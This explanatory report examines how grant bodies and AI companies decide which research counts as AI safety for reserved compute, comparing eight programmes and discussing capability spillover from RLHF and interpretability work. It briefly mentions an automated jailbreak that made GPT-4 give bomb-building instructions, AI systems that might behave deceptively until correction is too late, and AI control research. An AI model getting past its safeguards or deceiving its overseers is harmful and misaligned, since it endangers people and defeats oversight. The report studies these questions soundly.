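# Defining Eligible Safety Research for Dedicated Compute

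## What dedicated safety compute is and why its boundary has to be drawn

Dedicated safety compute is computing power, cloud credit or access to AI models that a government, charity or company reserves for research on making AI systems safe. An allocator, which might be a grant panel, a public agency or a team inside an AI company, decides which projects may use it. The decision is difficult because much of the research that makes AI systems safer also makes them more capable, and safety research uses the same chips and much of the same code as capabilities research.

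### Compute, and why safety experiments use so much of it

"Compute" is short for computing power. In practice it means time on the specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that train and run AI models. The usual unit is the GPU hour, which is one chip working for one hour. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Unlike a dataset or an algorithm, which any number of people can copy, compute is rivalrous, so an hour that one project uses is unavailable to any other. It is also easy to measure, and its owner can keep people from using it, which is much harder with data or code. These properties make compute practical to reserve, but they also mean that every project an allocator admits displaces another. This affects academic and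 nonprofit projects most because, as Sastry and colleagues note, they often struggle to secure enough compute when bidding against richer buyers.

Safety researchers could once do much of their work on paper or on small models, but useful work now often requires cutting-edge models, which are expensive and cumbersome to run. An experiment from the fellows programme at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows how such research uses compute. The fellows studied "subliminal learning", in which a model passes on a trait through data unrelated to it. They took a "teacher" model that preferred owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student also came to prefer owls. Misaligned behaviour spread the same way. The effect persisted even when the data was rigorously filtered, and appeared only when teacher and student shared the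 same base model. Establishing each of these points takes further training runs, with a different trait, with filtered data, and with a student built on another base model. The programme gives each fellow about $15,000 of compute a month.

Other awards are far larger. The UK government's *AI open access call*, which is not specific to safety, let each project apply for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours on a national supercomputer. The maximum is equivalent to about 160 GPUs running continuously for a year.

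### Who sets compute aside

A dedicated allocation usually takes one of four forms.

- A charity can run its own cluster and lend it out free, as CAIS, the Center for AI Safety, does with 256 A100 GPUs (data-centre chips made by Nvidia).
- A government can arrange cloud credits, as with the UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Project*, a fund that can add cloud computing and credits for using companies' models to its cash grants.
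- A government can also reserve part of a national research computer, in the way that the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) offered time on the country's AI Research Resource to one field, AI for science.
- An AI company can reserve a share of its own chips: in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to the alignment of superintelligent AI, a commitment that Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites as a forerunner of current proposals.

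The body that judges applications can be separate from the one that allocates the compute. Under the UK government's *Cloud access call*, for instance, the Hartree Centre, a public computing laboratory, allocates credits and lends software engineers after applications have been evaluated and eligibility has been decided. Some allocators also rely on another body's judgement. CAIS currently accepts new outside applicants only if they already hold an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder.

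Outsiders apply to the first three kinds of allocator, but a company's safety team competes more directly, sharing chips with colleagues who build stronger models and with paying customers. Gan, an economist, models a laboratory that starts with 50 percent of its compute in capabilities research (work that makes AI systems better at tasks in general, or cheaper to make so), 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in serving customers. Those shares are assumptions, though one reported figure for safety is also small. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20. That figure excludes compute used to serve customers, so it is not directly comparable with Gan's 5 percent. Anthropic's *Measurements for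 understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. Readers can learn little from such a percentage without knowing what the company counted as safety.

### The work that usually counts

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend without causing harm. The owl experiment counts as alignment research because it showed one way that unwanted behaviour can pass unnoticed from one model to another.

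Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings rather than its outputs. In 2024, Anthropic researchers isolated a pattern of activity inside one of their models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified the pattern, the bridge appeared in the model's answers to unrelated questions.

Robustness research studies whether a model still behaves safely under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. CAIS-supported researchers found an automatic way to bypass the safety guardrails of GPT-4 and other systems, which then produced material such as bomb-building instructions.

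Defensive work uses AI to protect people or systems, often against threats that have little to do with AI. One project on the CAIS cluster developed machine-learning methods for detecting malicious Android apps. It is debatable whether this counts as AI safety research, and an allocator with a narrower definition might have rejected it. Sastry and colleagues give a reason to use a broader definition. As cheaper hardware gives more people access to dangerous capabilities, society may want to have already used its best compute for cybersecurity and biosecurity.

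One complication in all of these fields is capability spillover, which is an improvement in general AI capability that results from safety work. The forum post *Anti-Slop Interventions?* claims that most research has both safety and capability implications in practice, whatever its label. In Gan's model, a regulator loses little by committing to a fixed safety share before knowing how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability. If it does, some of the compute reserved for safety speeds up the capability progress that the regulator wanted to outpace.

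The other complication is safety-washing, which means presenting capability work as safety work, deliberately or not. A project can have a large spillover without safety-washing if its authors describe it accurately.

### Three kinds of rule and one awkward project

An allocator can draw the boundary by a project's topic, aim or effect. These criteria can lead to very different decisions about the same project, as a hypothetical case shows.

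Suppose a university team asks for 200,000 GPU hours to train a language model to check its own reasoning. The model drafts an answer, reviews each step, flags any that look wrong and revises. Training rewards revisions that end in a correct answer. In a pilot on a small model, the share of answers containing a false statement fell from 20 to 14 percent, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 60 to 68.

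Under a rule by topic, the allocator checks whether the project's subject is on a list. The project is eligible if the list includes "truthfulness" and ineligible if it has only interpretability and robustness. Either way, nobody considers the mathematics score or weighs what the project would do. Such a rule is easy to apply and predictable, because two reviewers with the same list will mostly agree and applicants know where they stand. But an applicant can make a proposal fit a listed topic by changing its title, and a new idea has no topic to go under. CAIS softens its own list by considering other areas if the applicant justifies their impact on safety.

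Under a rule by aim, eligibility depends on what the team is trying to achieve. This team wants models whose statements a human supervisor can rely on, so it gets the compute hours. A second team that applied with identical code, data and pilot results, but said it hoped to win mathematics competitions, would get none. Yet both teams would run the same computations and produce models that were equally truthful and equally good at mathematics. Judging by aim does admit topics that nobody thought to list, and a team that cares about safety may make better choices about what to measure or publish. But the allocator has only the applicants' word for their intentions, and sincere people can be wrong about what their work will do.

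A rule by effect classifies a project by its likely effects on safety and capabilities, whatever anyone intends. Under this rule, the eight extra points in mathematics count against the self-checking project. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a strict version for companies that report how they use their chips. Compute counts as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also helps safety. Under that version, the self-checking project is capabilities research, and neither team is eligible. A milder version would weigh the gain in truthfulness against the gain in general ability, and might admit the project on condition that the team measures both.

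So the same experiment is eligible under the first rule, eligible or not depending on who applies under the second, and ineligible under a strict form of the third. The best argument for the third rule is that the allocator ultimately cares about effect. But applying it requires a forecast, because at the time of application nobody has run the full experiment, and a pilot on a small model is weak evidence about a large one. The line stays blurred even after the results are in. Dean and Larsen concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. And if *Anti-Slop Interventions?* is right about most research, a rule that bars every positive effect on capabilities would bar most safety research as well. A workable rule based on effect therefore needs a threshold, and choosing one requires much of the judgement that the rule seemed to replace.

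### Two ways to be wrong

Whichever rule it uses, the allocator will sometimes admit a project that should not count as safety research (a false inclusion) or reject one that should (a false exclusion).

A false inclusion first harms the next applicant in line, who would have used the hours for real safety work. It also harms the funder, whose money supports something it did not mean to fund. If the project speeds up capabilities, the harm extends to everyone exposed to the resulting systems, none of whom had a say in the award. Sastry and colleagues expect the great majority of academic and nonprofit users to put subsidised compute to good use. They still want oversight of its use, because poorly supervised science funding in other fields has paid for research that was unjustifiably risky or unethical.

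False exclusion first harms the rejected researchers. A university group that cannot afford market prices may have to drop the project or run it on a model too small to show the behaviour in question. A company team may be able to run the work under the capabilities budget instead, but there it competes with projects that promise a better product. False exclusion also harms the people the missing result would have protected. This loss is hard to see because a rejected project leaves nothing for critics to point to, whereas a bad award leaves a paper or a model. An allocator that learns only from visible mistakes will therefore probably become stricter over time.

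How strict the boundary should be depends on what the allocation is for. A grant programme looking for new ideas can accept doubtful applicants. The Foresight Institute's *Local Compute* programme encourages speculative, high-risk projects that could bring significant change if they succeed. Doubt about whether a project will succeed differs from doubt about whether it is safety research, but much the same reasoning applies to both, because the size of the award limits the waste. The first round of the Alignment Project gave more than £27 million to more than 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each on average. If one of them turns out to have been ordinary machine-learning research, the fund has lost under 2 percent of its money. If one doubtful applicant opens up a new line of work, that may make up for several such losses. This reasoning doesn't apply to projects that could do real harm,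 because the size of the grant doesn't limit the harm.

A cap on capabilities research works the other way round. Suppose a company with 100 units of research compute has agreed to spend no more than 20 on capabilities, and has another 15 units of work that could be either safety or capabilities. If the rules exempt the doubtful work and it does advance capabilities, the company can spend 35 units on capabilities, 75 percent over the limit, and still report full compliance. The exempt work will also grow, because the company now has a reason to move more work under that heading. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore want a definition that holds up even when companies change or reframe their activities to escape it. They would much rather count harmless work as capabilities than let real capabilities work go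 uncounted, which means they prefer false exclusion in the terms used here.

They do not take that preference to its extreme. They point out that counting everything a company does as capabilities research would be simple and almost impossible to game, but would leave the company no room to use its remaining compute for safety. So false exclusion is harmful even under a cap, and enough of it defeats part of the cap's purpose.

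A pledge to devote a minimum share of compute to safety creates incentives closer to those of a cap than those of a grant programme. The company that makes the pledge also decides which projects count as safety, so a broad definition lets it meet the pledge without reallocating any compute. If a company uses 6 percent of its research compute for safety work and relabels another 4 percent that was always a mix of safety and other research, it can report 10 percent while running the same experiments as before.

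## How compute programmes word what is eligible

Most programmes that offer compute for safety research define eligibility by topic or by aim, then add a clause that covers unlisted work. Some also ask applicants to argue that their project will reduce risk. Eight such programmes published scope statements that can be compared directly, and none excludes a project for making AI systems more capable. Whether a project that improves both safety and capability is eligible therefore depends on how the allocator interprets a few broad phrases.

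### Lists of topics

For its GPU cluster, CAIS refers applicants to the paper *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and to a course on machine learning (ML) safety. CAIS calls the resulting list of topics non-exhaustive, but only projects outside the list have to justify their impact on safety. In effect, CAIS judges projects on the list by their topic and other projects by their expected effect on safety. A standard robustness project could therefore get compute hours even if its main result were a more accurate model.

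How much a list admits depends on its broadest entry. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US programme that gives researchers time on public supercomputers and on machines that companies contribute. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy opened its first call in January 2024 and, as Dillon (2024) reported, took proposals until 1 March. The NAIRR Pilot wanted projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and named five research aims:

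- testing and validating AI systems;
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias;
- making models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy;
- making models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make them fail;
- assuring that models respect societal values and safety guarantees.

NAIRR called these "aims", but they work as topics because a reviewer can check a proposal against them without asking why the applicant wants the result.

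The entry on accuracy would admit a large part of ordinary machine-learning research, which usually aims to raise the share of cases that a model gets right. A better tumour detector, a better crop forecast and a language model that answers more exam questions correctly would all qualify. The condition about bias narrows this less than it seems to, since a team can often meet it by comparing error rates across groups and correcting the gaps. The hypothetical self-checking model would qualify because it makes fewer false statements. The rival team that only wanted to win mathematics competitions would also qualify, because of the same eight-point gain that makes the project capabilities research under Dean and Larsen's strict rule.

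The entry on testing is nearly as broad, because almost every machine-learning project tests the model it builds. NAIRR also introduced the five aims with "including but not limited to" and offered secondary consideration to projects in healthcare, the environment, infrastructure, AI education and other fields. So NAIRR used the safety theme to prioritise applicants, and very little research was ineligible.

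NAIRR advertised the round for safe and trustworthy AI, but the first 35 projects to receive computing time were mixed. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) lists work on the safety and security of language models and on privacy-preserving synthetic data. It also lists a project to map permafrost damage from satellite images, a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many tasks) for aquatic sciences and a project to identify agricultural pests. The department did not separate the projects that fitted the theme from those that NAIRR considered secondarily, so reviewers may not have regarded pest identification as AI safety.

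Thinking Machines, an AI company, names a single topic, model safety, for its 2026 grants, which provide access to models and support for up to six months. In *Safety Research Grants*, the company asks how directly a proposal addresses "important problems in model safety". It does not define model safety or list any exclusions. The word "model" probably rules out some work that CAIS has supported, such as using machine learning to detect malicious phone apps, where the danger comes from the apps, not a model. Since directness is a matter of degree, a doubtful project would rank lower but still be eligible. The company promised to review proposals within a week of the deadline, which leaves little time to investigate borderline cases.

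### How NAIRR moved away from safety

On 6 May 2024, the day the Department of Energy announced the first awards, NAIRR opened a second call with thirteen focus areas. *NAIRR Program*, a page from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), one of the government centres that provide NAIRR's machines, lists AI safety, reliability, security and privacy together as one area. The other twelve include cancer treatment, advanced manufacturing and the creation of open-source foundation models for specific applications. Building such models is capabilities research by most definitions, and it now had the same standing as safety research. The new awards lasted twelve months, up from six.

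After this change, it hardly mattered whether a project counted as safety research, because one that didn't could go under another heading. Reviewers therefore had little reason to argue about the label. But safety researchers also lost their priority and had to compete with everyone else for the same compute hours.

By 2026, NSF listed four goals for NAIRR: to accelerate AI and the discoveries it makes possible, to expand the AI workforce, to increase the use of public and private computing resources, and to advance "AI interpretability, security and trust". The last goal overlaps heavily with safety research, although it no longer uses the word "safety". In September 2026, NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre for the programme. The centre will turn the pilot, which by NSF's count has supported more than 800 research projects,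 into a lasting service. In *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the centre's deputy director says it is aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

The change of president may explain only one part of the new wording, the disappearance of the word "safety" from the goals. The pilot came out of President Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the first call used the same adjectives. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* instead places the programme in line with the current White House's AI Action Plan. But the broadening was planned from the start. Dillon had reported in January 2024 that a general call would probably follow in the spring, and Biden was still in office when safety became one area of thirteen.

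An American team with a safety project can still apply to NAIRR, but neither the thirteen focus areas nor the four goals reserve computing time for safety research. NAIRR now supports AI research in general and is no longer a dedicated safety allocation.

### Scope set by questions

The Alignment Project, the fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), uses two questions to define its scope. According to AISI's *Our priority research areas*, an eligible project will "aim to address" either of them:

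1. How can people prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even if the systems attempt them?
2. How can people design AI systems that do not attempt such actions in the first place?

Researchers usually call work on the first question AI control and work on the second alignment. AISI defines eligibility by what a project aims to do. It also publishes a long list of research problems arranged by discipline, but it welcomes projects that address either question without matching a listed problem.

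The questions exclude much of what NAIRR's first call would have admitted. A project to build a more accurate tumour detector, for example, would not qualify, because it does nothing to stop an AI system from taking dangerous actions. But the questions also allow methods that a list of machine-learning topics would probably leave out. The first grantees include a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules, incentives and control over information could shape the behaviour of AI systems.

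AISI is unusually welcoming to doubtful cases. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* states, "Where uncertain, we encourage you to apply", and AISI then decides whether the proposal is in scope. The first stage took applicants fairly little work, since it required a problem statement of at most 500 words. This policy addresses false exclusions that don't appear in rejection records because researchers assume they are ineligible and never apply.

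That policy gives the allocator more applications to read. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and initially announced 60 grants, or about one for every 13 applications. AISI did not report how many applications it rejected as out of scope and how many as weak, so the figures can't show how often the encouragement brought in good proposals that would otherwise not have been submitted.

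Shortlisted applicants also had four weeks to revise their plans with a research sponsor, an expert whom AISI assigned to them, so a proposal near the boundary could change after submission. The boundary also varied slightly between funders, because AISI lets each of the governments, charities and AI companies that fund the Alignment Project score applications by its own criteria.

A rule by aim can admit research on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. In one funded project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a new optimiser. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but researchers struggle to predict which of many possible solutions training will settle on. The Stanford optimiser follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome easier to predict and perhaps to steer towards aligned behaviour. The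 project therefore clearly bears on AISI's second question.

The project will also test whether a change to the model's attention blocks, the parts that relate words in a text to one another, can speed up training and improve performance. Faster training makes capable models cheaper to build, so this part of the project would count as capabilities research under a strict rule that judges research by its effects. AISI described the possible speed-up when it announced the award and mentioned no condition attached to it. The gain in capability doesn't disqualify the project under a rule that judges research by its aims.

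When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced these grants, it expected to open another round in the summer of 2026. But in August 2026 the institute said in a notice that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it expected to run other academic grants. For now, researchers who are unsure whether their work is eligible no longer have the clearest invitation to apply.

Schmidt Sciences also defines scope through research questions. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* groups the questions for its 2026 call under three aims: to understand and forecast misalignment; to develop measurements and remedies that still work in new conditions; and to address both the oversight of AI systems more capable than their supervisors and the risks that arise when many systems interact. Successful applicants can receive up to $1 million in the lower tier and about $5 million in the upper one. They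 can request either money for compute or time on Schmidt Sciences' own machines. A proposal need not match any question exactly if it clearly advances the scientific objective behind the relevant section. Reviewers of borderline proposals therefore have to work out the purpose of a question, which takes more expertise than matching a title to a list.

### Evidence of benefit, but not of spillover

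Schmidt Sciences also judges projects by their likely effects. According to its call, reviewers consider whether a project, if it succeeds, would advance the science of trustworthy AI, and whether there is a "plausible argument" that this will meaningfully reduce risks from the most advanced systems. This requirement makes it harder to win a grant merely by choosing a fashionable topic. For instance, a team studying how models represent goals has to explain how its findings would reduce those risks.

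However, Schmidt Sciences does not ask in the call how the work would affect general capability. The self-checking team could argue, sincerely and correctly, that fewer false statements would help human supervisors, without mentioning the mathematics score. A reviewer might raise the omission, but the published criteria give no particular reason to.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds science and technology, applies a similar test to a more mixed programme, its Nodes, where grantees work on both AI for science and AI safety. Its request for proposals, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, offered grants, typically between $30,000 and $100,000, for building computing clusters that individuals and communities can own. It closed on 31 October 2026. Example projects include a cluster that an ordinary person could set up at home, software to run it and a business case for selling such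 clusters widely. Foresight judges each application by its fit with this subject and by how far it could reduce existential risks from AI, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future.

Some projects will meet one of these conditions much more easily than the other. A home cluster obviously fits the subject, but its effect on existential risk is disputable. Foresight argues that five companies hold 71 percent of the world's AI compute, and that independent safety researchers who rent from large providers could face higher prices or lose access. The counterargument is that a cheap, private cluster will run capabilities research as readily as safety research. Foresight acknowledges that open compute can be dangerous in some ways but thinks that concentrating it is risky too. Foresight's eligibility rule applies to the people who build the cluster. Once a buyer has one at home, no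 allocator decides what runs on it, whereas CAIS keeps its machines and can decide who uses them.

Foresight also requires grantees to release their code, data and outputs as open source. NAIRR Pilot applicants had to agree that all results would be open and publishable. Openness lets other safety researchers check and reuse the work, and it makes a publicly funded programme easier to justify. But if a project has a large capability spillover, open release lets everyone benefit from it, including companies that are building stronger models. Neither programme's published terms make an exception for such projects.

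### What the programmes rule out

Schmidt Sciences publishes the longest list of exclusions. Schmidt Sciences will not consider the following under the 2026 call:

- projects exclusively about interpretability;
- searches for jailbreaks (ways around a model's safety guardrails) with no link to the basic science of robustness;
- general tests of capability with no clear link to safety;
- near-term product engineering;
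- research on fairness, accountability and bias that does not bear on the agenda's questions;
- policy and governance;
- work on the authenticity of content, such as watermarking;
- tests of certain dangerous capabilities that require security clearance or access to dangerous materials;
- model safeguards such as filters on what goes into and comes out of a model.

Several of these would count as safety research elsewhere. NAIRR's first call named interpretability, and CAIS-supported researchers found the automatic method of bypassing guardrails. The exclusions here often reflect a division of labour between programmes. Schmidt Sciences sends projects that are only about interpretability to a separate programme, which focuses especially on deceptive behaviour by models (Schmidt Sciences, *AI Interpretability*). So rejection from this call does not necessarily mean that reviewers regard the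 work as capabilities research.

Two of the exclusions are related to capabilities research but don't cover it. The ban on general capability tests applies to measuring what models can do, not to improving it. The ban on product engineering would exclude a team that wants to ship an application soon, but not one looking for a better training method. Neither ban covers the Stanford optimiser project.

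Funders can screen out some capability work indirectly by considering who else would pay for it. In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and other funders in a call for research on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact on behalf of different people or companies. Grants of up to $1 million can cover cloud computing. Under the heading "philanthropic fit", the foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* includes a test of whether some failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. The self-checking project would do badly on this test even if it concerned interacting agents, because AI companies already have good reason to pay for better mathematical reasoning.

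AISI uses a similar condition in its Challenge Fund, which gives up to £200,000 per project and sometimes adds compute. In *Grants*, AISI asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". It favours listed priority areas but accepts other topics relevant to safe and secure AI.

These conditions are useful, but they don't measure safety. A funder could reject a filter that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous advice because a company might willingly pay for it, even though the filter is plainly safety work. An obscure training method that no company has noticed could pass, and then turn out to make models much stronger. The Cooperative AI Foundation's FAQ does exclude one kind of work, but only research whose outcomes focus on advocating specific policies or legislation.

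None of the eight programmes has a published clause that excludes work meant to raise capabilities. The omission is understandable, because a proposal that had nothing to do with safety would fail most of the tests of fit anyway, with NAIRR the clear exception, and a blanket exclusion could bar much genuine safety research. The missing clause matters most for mixed projects, where one reviewer may see a capability gain as a welcome extra and another as a reason to refuse. An allocator could reduce that uncertainty without banning anything by asking every applicant to estimate the gain and say how the team would measure it, which none of the eight requires in its published scope.

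### When another funder decides

CAIS accepts new outside users only if they are Schmidt Sciences safety grantees, which gives that funder part of the eligibility decision. The condition applies to the researcher, not the project. CAIS still publishes its own topics, and it considers a request for compute only after the applicant has satisfied Schmidt Sciences.

This arrangement saves CAIS work because Schmidt Sciences has already paid for an expert review. It also makes the cluster less likely to attract people who only want free GPUs. But a researcher whom Schmidt Sciences wrongly rejects loses both the grant and any chance of using the cluster, and CAIS never sees the proposal that might have persuaded it to grant access.

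Grant conditions unrelated to safety also limit who can use the cluster. Schmidt Sciences caps indirect costs, the overheads that a university charges on a grant, at 10 percent. A university that insists on a higher rate can't take the grant, so its researchers can't newly join the cluster, even though it is free to use. The 2026 call closed on 17 May, so a researcher who had a good idea in June would need an earlier grant or another Schmidt Sciences programme to get access.

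The exclusions also have consequences that CAIS and Schmidt Sciences may not have intended. Suppose a newcomer wants to use the CAIS cluster to search for jailbreaks, with no larger theory of robustness in mind. CAIS has supported work on bypassing guardrails before, but Schmidt Sciences would not fund this project under its 2026 call. The newcomer would have to win a safety grant for something else before asking CAIS for time, while an established grantee with the same idea could ask immediately.

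Schmidt Sciences also helps to fund the Alignment Project and manages the joint call on interacting agents. It does not control these programmes the way it controls entry to the CAIS cluster, because they have other funders with their own views. But when one organisation takes part in several decisions, a researcher with an unusual idea of what makes AI safe has fewer independent chances to make their case.

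| Programme | Resource | Kind of rule | Exclusions | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS cluster | Free time on 256 A100 GPUs | Topic; effect for unlisted topics | New outside users without a Schmidt Sciences safety grant | Applicant must justify the impact on safety |
| NAIRR Pilot, first call, 2024 | Time on public supercomputers | Topic, though worded as aims | No field of research | Secondary consideration for other fields |
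| NAIRR in 2026, as described by NSF | Computing, data and models | General AI research; no safety boundary | No capability exclusion in its goals | Safety label rarely matters |
| Alignment Project, run by AISI | Grants, cloud computing and model credits | Aim, set by two questions | None listed by subject | Encouraged to apply; AISI decides |
| Challenge Fund, run by AISI | Grants; compute case by case | Topic, plus need for the funding | Work that would happen anyway | Other relevant topics welcome |
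| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Grants, compute funding or cluster time | Aim, plus effect on safety | Nine kinds of work; none for raising capabilities | Judged by the objective behind the questions |
| Cooperative AI Foundation joint call, 2026 | Grants that can pay for cloud computing | Aim, plus lack of commercial interest | Policy advocacy | Judged by the intention behind the questions |
| Thinking Machines, 2026 | Model access for up to six months | Topic, as a matter of degree | None listed | Ranked by how directly they address model safety |
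| Foresight Institute local compute, 2026 | Grants to build clusters | Topic, plus effect on existential risk | Work that grantees will not open-source | Speculative projects encouraged |

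## How research done for safety also improves capabilities

Safety research can improve capabilities in at least four ways. Researchers may develop a training method that makes models more useful, learn something about a model's internal workings that helps others design a better one, build a test that developers then use as a target, or build AI agents that can also do other kinds of research. Sometimes the safety team produces the capability gain itself, which a careful reviewer might predict, and sometimes another team produces it months or years later.

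### Training models on human preferences

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, and a "reward model" learns to predict which they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

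Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and explained why in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by their likely consequences, then train it towards the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a deceptive system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to took no interest in these problems because they had a more mundane objection, that human ratings cost too much to train on. Christiano wanted to answer that objection with a working system.

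He considered using feedback from an algorithm, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing. In that first project, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. An early attempt with language models didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then started a larger team, which finished its first language-model project in 2019, and Ryan Lowe later led the effort to put the method into production.

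Lowe's work led to InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to compare its answers with those of GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This was commercially valuable because small models are much cheaper to run. Whether the small model was more capable depends on what "capable" means. It was much better at doing what users asked, but it almost certainly contained less knowledge than GPT-3, and the training lowered scores on some standard language tests unless the team mixed in some of the original training data.

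Christiano accepts that RLHF made AI more useful but denies that it sped up progress much. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to accelerate it, so he expects their incidental contribution to be small. He also thinks that imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well, and that companies would eventually have adopted RLHF anyway. He guessed "wildly" that he was among the 100 people who most accelerated AI in that period, though not the top 10, and that he brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

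He weighs several benefits against that cost. Some proposals for supervising stronger systems, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, use the same components as RLHF. Researchers also learn more from the failures of a real system than from arguments about a hypothetical one. And he thinks holding RLHF back would only have delayed some of the progress, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up abruptly.

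Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments. ChatGPT had just come out, and he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated RLHF's effect at roughly $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, because ChatGPT had raised OpenAI's valuation and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same work, since the only other capabilities-focused company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. When UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, Habryka raised his estimate by half.

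Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Neither he nor Habryka had clean evidence. OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained on selected examples and the next with RLHF, and Christiano cited comparisons that showed a modest difference. Other commenters pointed out that the newer model might also have had better data. Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he thought behaved too poorly to be a viable product, but he was guessing as an outsider that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF.

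Their estimates were closer than they first seemed. Habryka's $10 billion was a 2 to 5 percent increase in total AI investment, which he counted as $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT sped up progress by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra money would do three to five times as much harm as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building general AI.

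A reviewer in 2017 could not have produced these figures, because they depend on what companies would have done otherwise and how the public would react to a product that didn't exist. But the reviewer could have asked what problem the project would solve. Christiano himself says RLHF research isn't automatically alignment research, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. The first project had one, because few people believed training on human judgement was practical. A similar proposal today would need a different argument, such as that it offers a way to get correct answers in subjects where human supervisors can't check them. So the same method can be eligible at first but not once companies use it routinely.

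### Learning how models work

In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", components of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. If a story has mentioned Harry Potter, they help the model predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". The finding helped explain how models learn from the text they are given.

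Within a year, other researchers had used it to design a faster kind of model. Standard language models compare every word in a text with every other word, so doubling the length of the text quadruples this part of the computation. In state space models, which carry a running summary forward through the text, doubling the length only slightly more than doubles the computation. But these models were bad at what induction heads do, which is recall earlier words. The team that designed H3, a state space architecture, tested for this weakness and added a layer to correct it. Another team built on H3 to make another architecture, Hyena.

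In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) confirmed with the researchers who wrote two capabilities papers that work on induction heads had been a core motivation for those papers. Beyond those two cases, they attributed very few capability gains to research on the insides of particular networks. They didn't find this record reassuring, because they expected interpretability tools to become useful for safety and capabilities at about the same rate. Perhaps the tools had done little for capabilities because they weren't yet good enough to do much.

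Hobbhahn and Chan's case for publishing is that alignment probably needs many people, who can't build on work they haven't seen. But nobody can withdraw a result once it is public, and most readers at a machine-learning conference care more about capabilities than alignment. A few results will also have most of the impact. For instance, a breakthrough in understanding superposition, the way models pack many concepts into the same neurons, might make models both easier to interpret and ten times cheaper to run. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore suggest showing foundational findings to a few trusted people first and widely publishing low-risk work, such as another example of a known mechanism. Allocators that require open results, such as the Foresight Institute and the NAIRR Pilot, rule out this compromise.

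The researchers they consulted disagreed. Stephen Casper pointed out that methods for making networks more interpretable usually make them perform worse, so that work often has a negative effect on capabilities. Lucius Bushnaq thought that reliable alignment would require understanding a model well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that such knowledge could also massively improve capabilities. Neel Nanda was less worried about publication than about which projects to pursue, since most research that would directly cause harm if published probably isn't worth doing. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* takes a position between these, praising the field but insisting that the trade-off is real.

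Nanda also proposed asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models. This question suits an allocator better than a secrecy policy does, and a reviewer can ask it before the work begins. The induction-heads project would have passed, but the later use of its findings in H3 would still have been hard to foresee.

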